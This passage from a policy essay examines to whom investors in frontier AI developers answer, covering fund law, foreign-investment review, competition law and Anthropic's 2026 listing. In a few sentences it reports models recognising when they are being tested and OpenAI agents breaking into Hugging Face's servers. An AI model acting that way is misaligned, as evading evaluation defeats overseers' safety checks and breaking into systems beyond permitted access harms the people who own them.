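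A licensed tester would make investors' conditions more useful. A fund that can't judge a model itself could write a contract that makes an instalment depend on the tester's approval. Every fund could use the same certificate, so a developer would find it harder to avoid the condition by turning to another fund. If a large supplier such as Nvidia, which signed the accord and invests in OpenAI, sold its newest chips only to certified developers, the condition would also reach companies that no fund can influence. Nvidia would lose sales, so a government that wanted the condition kept would probably have to make it law.

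## To whom investors answer

An investor who changes what a developer does usually has to justify it to somebody, but seldom to the people the change puts at risk. Accountability here means a duty to explain oneself to someone who can impose a consequence, which is similar to the definition the political scientist Mark Bovens proposed in 2007. This excludes much of what firms call accountability. A venture firm that publishes a report on its responsible AI work explains itself, but if the report is poor, outsiders can only complain.

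The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane distinguished in 2005 between answering to the people who gave you power and answering to the people your power affects. The two groups are much the same for a town council, whose voters also use the roads, but they hardly overlap for investors in frontier AI, who owe nearly all their legal duties to the people who supplied the money.

### Duties that follow the money

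A venture firm answers first to its limited partners. Their agreement with the firm typically entitles them to audited yearly accounts, and a committee of the larger ones approves deals in which the firm has a conflict of interest. Limited partners who lose confidence can stay out of the next fund, sue over a breach of the agreement or, with enough votes, replace the firm. These rights concern their money. Limited partners can also ask whether a developer tests its models properly, but the firm doesn't have to act on their opinion.

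Suppose a teacher's pension fund puts $100 million into a $2 billion venture fund that owns 1% of an AI developer, giving the pension fund an indirect share of 0.05%. The teacher may be able to vote for a pension trustee, the trustees can decline to invest in the venture firm's next fund in three years, and the firm can raise her concerns with the founders. The trustees have a legal duty to protect her pension but not her safety.

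Some venture firms have resisted even limited disclosure. Sequoia dropped the University of California as an investor in 2003, after a lawsuit over the university's refusal to publish its venture funds' returns. Several states have since exempted details of a fund's portfolio companies from public records requests.

Strategic investors such as Amazon and Google answer to their own shareholders, who receive quarterly accounts, which are also public, and can sue if a company misleads them. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 American filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before the company had published any accounts of its own. Such filings can show what a stake is worth, but rarely what the investor asked the developer to do.

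Directors have a duty to watch for serious dangers in their own company's business. In 2015 three people died of listeria from ice cream made by Blue Bell, a Texas company, and a shareholder sued the directors for having no system to monitor food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019, and it settled for $60 million. The money went to the company, because the directors' duty was to the company and its shareholders, and the victims' families had to rely on other law. A similar suit against Amazon's directors would concern Amazon's losses, not the harm a model had done to people outside the company.

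Sovereign funds answer to governments. Singapore's finance ministry owns GIC, and the country's president must approve appointments to its board. GIC publishes its average return over twenty years but not the size of its portfolio. The Qatar Investment Authority reports to a council under the emir. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs Abu Dhabi's MGX. Governments can require more openness from such funds. Norway's oil fund publishes every shareholding, and parliament debates the fund's ethical guidelines.

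| Investor | Answers to | Must explain | Possible consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venture firm | Limited partners | Returns, fees and conflicts of interest | No money for the next fund, or a lawsuit |
| Strategic investor | Its own shareholders | Anything that materially affects its finances | A lower share price, a lawsuit or new directors |
| Sovereign fund | Its government | Whatever the government asks | Less money, or new managers |
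| Index fund manager | Savers in the fund | How closely it tracks the index, and how it voted | Savers move their money |

None of these investors owes an explanation to a person whom a developer's model might harm, unless that person happens also to have invested.

### The balancing duty and its limits

Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider the interests of people other than shareholders. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on users.

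The duty to weigh the public benefit lets directors consider outsiders' interests but doesn't make directors answerable to outsiders. Delaware's statute provides that directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. If a city's water supply failed after criminals misused a model, the city could sue the developer for negligence, but only shareholders could sue the directors for weighing the city's interests badly.

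Anthropic's listing made these suits much easier for shareholders to bring. Plaintiffs must own 2% of a company's shares or, only if the company is listed, $2 million worth, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*. At Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, 2% would have cost about $19 billion, and neither GIC nor Sequoia, with about 1% each, could have sued alone. Now about 24,000 shares at the offering price are enough. Thousands of investors can therefore sue, and some of them may care a great deal about safety, though a campaign group would still have to buy shares or recruit shareholders.

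Such a case may be hard to win. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that there are very few court rulings, and that the online marketplace Etsy gave this uncertainty in 2017 as one reason for not converting to a public benefit corporation. A plaintiff would also need evidence, but under the Delaware Code a company must publish its progress report, adopt an outside standard or seek certification only if its charter requires this. Boston 25 News points out that public benefit is also likely to be much harder to measure than profit, particularly at AI companies, whose leaders have presented the technology as the answer to many of humanity's problems. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the outlet that someone immersed in Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about how to measure it.

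### Laws on funds, foreign money and rivals

Legislators have written several laws that bind investors directly, though for purposes other than safety.

The rules on venture firms protect their clients. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a managing firm owes its client a fiduciary duty, meaning it must put the client's interests ahead of its own. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that would have gone further by requiring registered firms to send investors quarterly statements on fees and performance. It would also have limited how all private fund advisers, including venture firms that the Act exempts from registration, could give some investors better terms than others or charge a fund for the cost of government investigations.

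Six industry groups, including the National Venture Capital Association, sued, and on 5 June 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously struck down the rule. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court held that neither section of the Act the SEC relied on authorised the rule. JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates the SEC’s Private Fund Adviser Rules* explains that the court reasoned in part that an adviser's client is the fund itself, so the adviser has a duty to disclose only to the fund. On this view, a venture firm has no statutory duty to disclose even to the pension funds whose money it manages, and they have to negotiate for disclosure. The law firm Kramer Levin reads the decision to mean that the SEC can't write rules to protect investors sophisticated enough to be allowed into such funds.

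Foley's *Fifth Circuit Rules SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) stresses that the older duties still apply, including the duty to disclose conflicts of interest. A firm that holds OpenAI in one fund and Anthropic in another would have such a conflict if helping one fund hurt the other. Even the rule the court struck down would not have required the firm to tell its limited partners anything about how either company tests its models.

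The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments that could threaten national security, and the president can block or undo them. Since 2018 the committee has also been able to review some small stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to important unpublished technical information, or a part in substantive decisions about the technology or data. A foreign investor with a 1% stake and none of these rights generally falls outside its review.

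The rule gives foreign funds that want to avoid a review a reason not to ask developers for confidential safety results. Asking for a developer's results on whether its model can help attack computer networks, for example, might turn an exempt stake into one that the committee can review.

American law also limits where American investors can put their money. Since 2 January 2025, Treasury rules have barred them from investing in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences, or that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass surveillance uses. Investors must report deals involving some less powerful systems. Publicly traded shares are generally exempt. In December 2025 Congress enacted a similar regime and gave the Treasury 450 days to write the regulations.

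Officials reportedly questioned the venture firm Benchmark about its 2025 investment in Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese founders. This law holds investors publicly responsible for the technology they pay for. But it works by forbidding investments, so it cannot make an investor use a stake well. It also protects Americans from a rival state, not the wider public from dangerous models.

### Owners of rival developers

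Competition law applies because many investors own parts of both leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. These investors include Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, MGX, Sequoia and Coatue. The Clayton Act prohibits stock purchases that may substantially lessen competition, but exempts stock bought solely for investment and not used to reduce competition. It also bars the same person from serving as a director of two large competitors. American merger rules generally require advance notice only for purchases of voting stock, so an investor can buy a very large non-voting stake without giving notice.

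In 2024, the British competition authority examined whether Google had acquired "material influence" over Anthropic's policy through their partnership, which is close to asking whether an investor governs the company. It concluded that Google had not. It did not decide whether Amazon's stake gave Amazon such influence, because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply.

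An investor in two rival developers has a reason to want both to be cautious only if its holdings in them are similar, since it then gains little when one takes customers from the other. Amazon has 14.6% of Anthropic's issued stock and a little under 6% of OpenAI. If OpenAI rushed out a model and took $50 billion of value from Anthropic, Amazon would gain about $3 billion on its OpenAI stake and lose $7.3 billion on its Anthropic stake. If Anthropic did the same to OpenAI, Amazon would come out about $4.3 billion ahead. Based on these stakes alone, Amazon would want Anthropic to hurry while OpenAI held back. Even if an investor did have similar holdings in both, competition law might treat its attempts to make them more cautious as collusion.

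These laws encourage investors to hold small, passive stakes without voting rights. This limits the harm investors can do by interfering, but it also discourages them from asking questions and setting conditions that could make AI safer.

### Money from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi

State-owned investors are a hard case because they hold shares as private investors do but are public institutions. If private investors lack legitimacy because no public body supervises them, a government-owned fund might seem like an improvement.

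Anthropic has taken money from several state investors. Singh lists GIC, Temasek (also Singaporean) and MGX among its backers, and Anthropic's announcement of its September 2025 round named the Qatar Investment Authority. GIC has the closest relationship with Anthropic. Its stake, built up over three rounds, was worth about $15 billion at the listing price, according to Chong's *'IPO and beyond': GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut*. The fund's technology head said it would stay invested after the listing, and that Anthropic's emphasis on developing AI responsibly had strengthened its confidence. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) reports that GIC has also introduced Anthropic to business leaders and, in August 2026, joined a partnership to build data centres for it. A developer may find it harder to ignore a partner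 that helps build its data centres than a holder of 1% of its stock.

In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states and acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He wanted the money to be purely financial and to carry no control, but he recognized that investors who might join the next round have some soft power over a company that expects to need them.

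That threat has weakened, because Anthropic no longer needs any one fund's money. In 2024, when the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares, a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of them. Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. No public evidence suggests that a sovereign investor has asked Anthropic to change a model, a safeguard or a release. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has looked at any of these stakes.

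If one of these funds did press Anthropic to release a model early, it would answer to its own government, and a Brazilian or an American whom the model harmed could not demand anything of it. GIC's managers would answer to Singapore's government, and through it to Singapore's voters, mainly for the returns on the national reserves. Residents of Qatar and Abu Dhabi cannot vote their rulers out. A state that owns shares also has interests of its own, such as getting chips and data centres, which may conflict with caution.

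### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made the company and its investors explain more to more people. The company had to publish its accounts and the main risks of buying its stock. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing concerned risks. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, had devoted 38 pages to risks.

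Some of these disclosures matter to people who will never own shares. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes Anthropic's admission that models may recognise when staff are testing them, which places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also reports that the company didn't publish how much it spends on safety, though it had separately said safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic warned that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure.

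A prospectus describes dangers as risks to investors. Anthropic told investors that rapid progress might leave it too little time for safety measures, and listed the resulting harms as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal business. Most press reports treated the warnings as extraordinary. Both descriptions are fair, because few companies mention extinction in a share offering, but Anthropic's founders have said much more about it elsewhere.

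SEC staff reviewed Anthropic's filing for months before the public saw it. Its seven drafts are now public, and The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares them. A deal lawyer infers from the edits that officials pushed Anthropic to replace flattering measures of revenue with historical ones. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that a table of contractual obligations stayed blank until November, when it showed $895.4 billion. It cautions that not every change follows an official's comment. The edits these accounts pick out concern money and voting control, and neither account describes officials pressing for more detail on how the company tests its models.

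Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover their losses from a company over a material misstatement or omission in its prospectus, even if the mistake was honest. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had falsely claimed that outsiders tested all its models, and the share price fell to $50 when the truth came out. A buyer of 1,000 shares at the $83 offering price could claim up to $33,000. A hospital harmed by an untested model could not recover its losses under the Act.

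Long lists of risks also protect the company, because a buyer whom it warned has less to sue over. The Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers who sue over a registration statement must show that their shares were issued under it. This is easy while only newly issued shares are trading. But Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that Anthropic's lock-up terms allowed staff, former staff and directors other than the founders to sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading, so people who bought on the exchange may struggle to prove which kind they got. They could still sue for fraud, but would have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

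A lock-up is a promise by existing holders not to sell for a time after a listing. Most of Anthropic's holders are locked up for up to 180 days, and the founders and holders of more than 0.5% for up to 365 days, with earlier releases on set dates. The founders may transfer up to 29% of their holdings after the first-quarter results of 2027. The Legal 500 notes that early releases let venture funds return cash or shares to limited partners who have waited years for them. This makes the firms more accountable to their own backers, but it also shortens the time for which they share in the consequences of advice they gave as owners. For example, a fund that urged a developer to cut corners in January and sold its shares in June would lose nothing on them if the resulting accident happened in September.

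Public shareholders got information and the right to sell, but hardly any power to decide. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) states that they could do "nothing" if management failed, since the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. The trust's hold on the board is also weaker than a simple majority suggests. Boston 25 News reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors outright and nominates a seventh, whose appointment or removal needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Gadinis concludes that the trust might not be able to remove a majority of directors. He puts more faith in openness, because a listed company has to keep answering questions from people whose money it wants.

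People without shares could voice their concerns in other ways. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei the month before the listing to warn that it could bring risk into the financial system, and protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Neither Warren nor the protesters could make the company reply, though Warren's party will control both chambers of Congress from January.

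### Must whoever decides on public risk answer to the public?

Many people feel that investors shouldn't decide how much danger strangers face, however well they choose. The feeling can be set out as an argument:

1. A frontier developer's decisions about training, security and release can expose people outside the company to serious harm.
2. Most of those people haven't agreed to the risk and can't avoid it.
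3. An investor who governs such a decision helps to impose the risk.
4. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on people without their agreement must answer to them.
5. Investors answer to those who supply their money.
6. So investors shouldn't have the last word on such decisions. Some body that the people at risk can hold to account should be able to overrule them.

The first premise is hard for developers to deny now that their own prospectuses and incident reports support it. The third premise applies to few investors so far. SoftBank, for example, pressed for a change in how OpenAI divided its profits, which put nobody outside the company at physical risk. If investors rarely govern safety decisions, the argument applies mainly to founders, trustees and staff, who are no more accountable to the public than investors are. The argument would matter more if a policymaker proposed relying on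 investors instead of regulation.

The fourth premise needs care, because people can answer to others without needing their votes. Pedestrians don't elect drivers, but driving is generally accepted as legitimate because drivers hold licences under laws that pedestrians helped to make, carry insurance, and pay if they injure someone. Developers can already be taken to court for ordinary harms. After a catastrophe, however, a lawsuit would be a poor remedy. Anthropic says it may be unable to insure against the damage, and victims might have to compete for its assets with suppliers to whom it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars. The investors behind the decision would normally lose no more than the value of their shares. This is the best reason to want public control in advance where the possible harm is very large, but it doesn't apply to most of a developer's decisions.

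A government answers to more of the people at risk than a pension fund does, but not to all of them. American voters can remove American officials, but people in other countries, who are exposed to the same models, can't. The European Union's law gives its residents some influence over American developers, while people in smaller countries may have none.

### Captured, vindictive or ignorant states

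Defenders of private power reply that this argument relies on an idealized state. Investors have spent heavily to shape AI law, one of them drafted national policy while his firm held stakes in the industry, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to drop two restrictions. The public may be no safer if it can overrule investors only through such a government.

All of that is true, but it weakens the claim that public control makes AI safer more than the claim that the public is entitled to that control. A captured legislature fails in its duty, and voters, courts and journalists can hold it to account, whereas a venture firm that thinks only of its returns is doing its job. A company can likewise at least challenge government retaliation in court, as Anthropic did with partial success. The reply would succeed against a state so captured that no election or court could correct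 it, and people will disagree about how close any government is to that.

Investor pressure can also loosen public commitments. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify its 2025 agreement, should the structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. The states would still have to consent and defend that decision to voters.

Critics are right that legislators lack technical expertise. Few senators could design a test for dangerous abilities in a model, but most fund managers couldn't either. Legislatures deal with technical subjects by setting an aim and appointing specialists. Central bank governors, for example, set interest rates without a popular vote, but under a mandate that the legislature can change. Legislators' lack of expertise is a reason to delegate the details, and whoever receives that power can still answer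 to the public.

### Consent and exit

The remaining reply is that markets discipline private power without any vote. The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a failing organisation, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Customers can exit by cancelling, employees by resigning and shareholders by selling. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to leave. Consent also matters, because a bank that signs a contract for a model accepts the risks it knows about.

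Only people who have a relationship with a developer can hold it accountable by ending that relationship. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, which they could have done whether or not Hugging Face was a customer. If an agent disables a hospital, the patients have no contract with the developer to cancel.

Investors who can sell their shares also gain little influence by doing so. A shareholder who sells because a developer is reckless must find a buyer, who will probably mind the recklessness less. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical investors who sell their shares have almost no effect on the companies' cost of capital. Mass selling might hurt more at a company whose staff hold a lot of stock, but buyers of Anthropic's shares have so far been eager.

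Defenders of markets can object that if a lack of consent makes investors' power illegitimate, it seems to do the same for the state's, since hardly anyone has agreed to live under a government and moving abroad is harder than changing banks. But the argument above doesn't depend on consent being the only source of legitimacy. People who never agreed to a government can still vote against it, sue it and demand its records, while people at risk from an investor's decision can do none of these to the investor. Where a state denies its people those powers, its officials have no better claim than a fund manager to decide what risks they run.
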